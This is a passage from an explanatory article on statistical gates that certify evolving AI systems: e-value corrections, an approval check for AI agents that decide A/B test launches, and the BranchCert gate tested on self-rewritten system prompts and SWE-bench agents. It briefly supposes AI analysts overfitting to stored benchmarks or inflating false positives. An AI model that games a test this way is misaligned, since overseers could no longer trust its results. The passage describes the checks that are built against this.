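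The 5% limit applies to a single update. For many updates, Zhou and colleagues recommend applying e-BH to the gamblers' final wealth, or e-LOND if the updates arrive one after another. The result also applies only to the prompts in the pool, so SOLD does not protect against overfitting to them.

### Approving the analyst before the test

In the experiments so far, a fixed test judged a changing AI system. Companies may also let an AI agent analyse their A/B tests and decide what to launch, and then the judge itself can change. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, require every new version of such an agent to pass a check before it may decide anything:

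1. Freeze the new version of the analyst.
2. Simulate many new A/B tests in which the change has no benefit, under a range of conditions.
3. Count how often the analyst launches the useless change, and calculate an upper confidence limit for its false-positive rate.
4. Approve the analyst only if that limit is at most 4.52% under every condition.

The confidence limits become stricter with each new version, so the chance of ever approving an analyst with a false-positive rate above 4.52% is at most 0.5%. Together, these two limits keep the risk of a false positive in each later decision at or below 5%. Each check uses new simulated data, so analysts cannot overfit to it as they could to a stored benchmark.

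Sun and colleagues tested this on simulated experiments in a shopping app. In each of ten rounds, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed one change to the analyst, meant to help it detect more real improvements. The analyst's false-positive rate reached 18.3% without the check and was at most 4.4% with it. With the check, the analyst also kept 96% of the power of an ideal procedure that approves only valid changes.

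The same idea can cover people who choose among several analyses. Suppose a company permits five methods and lets each team pick one after seeing the data. The company can check the false-positive rate of launching whenever at least one of the five methods would allow it. If that rate is at most 5%, it stays at or below 5% however the teams choose among the five.

However, the guarantee covers only conditions like the simulated ones. For example, a check that leaves out returning users would not detect an analyst that counts them as new. The 5% limit also applies to each decision separately, so a company that runs many tests still needs to correct for the number of tests.

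### The closest case to many teams

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, designed a gate called BranchCert and, in one experiment, tested it on systems built by different developers. The gate compares a batch of candidates with the current version. All candidates attempt the tasks in the same random order, so the current version needs to be scored only once per task. The gate accepts a named candidate, rejects them all as not good enough, or runs out of budget without a verdict. The rounds share one error budget, which keeps the chance of even one wrong verdict across all rounds below the chosen limit.

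In six recorded runs in which a language model rewrote its own system prompt, BranchCert's verdicts were all correct, and it read an average of 19.4% of the scores to reach them. Its conclusions, like SOLD's, apply only to a fixed set of tasks.

Wang and colleagues also applied BranchCert to agents from the leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, taking the agents in the order developers had submitted them. This resembles many teams trying to get their changes into one model. But the submissions already existed, so no developer could respond to BranchCert's decisions, build on an accepted agent or decide when to end a test.
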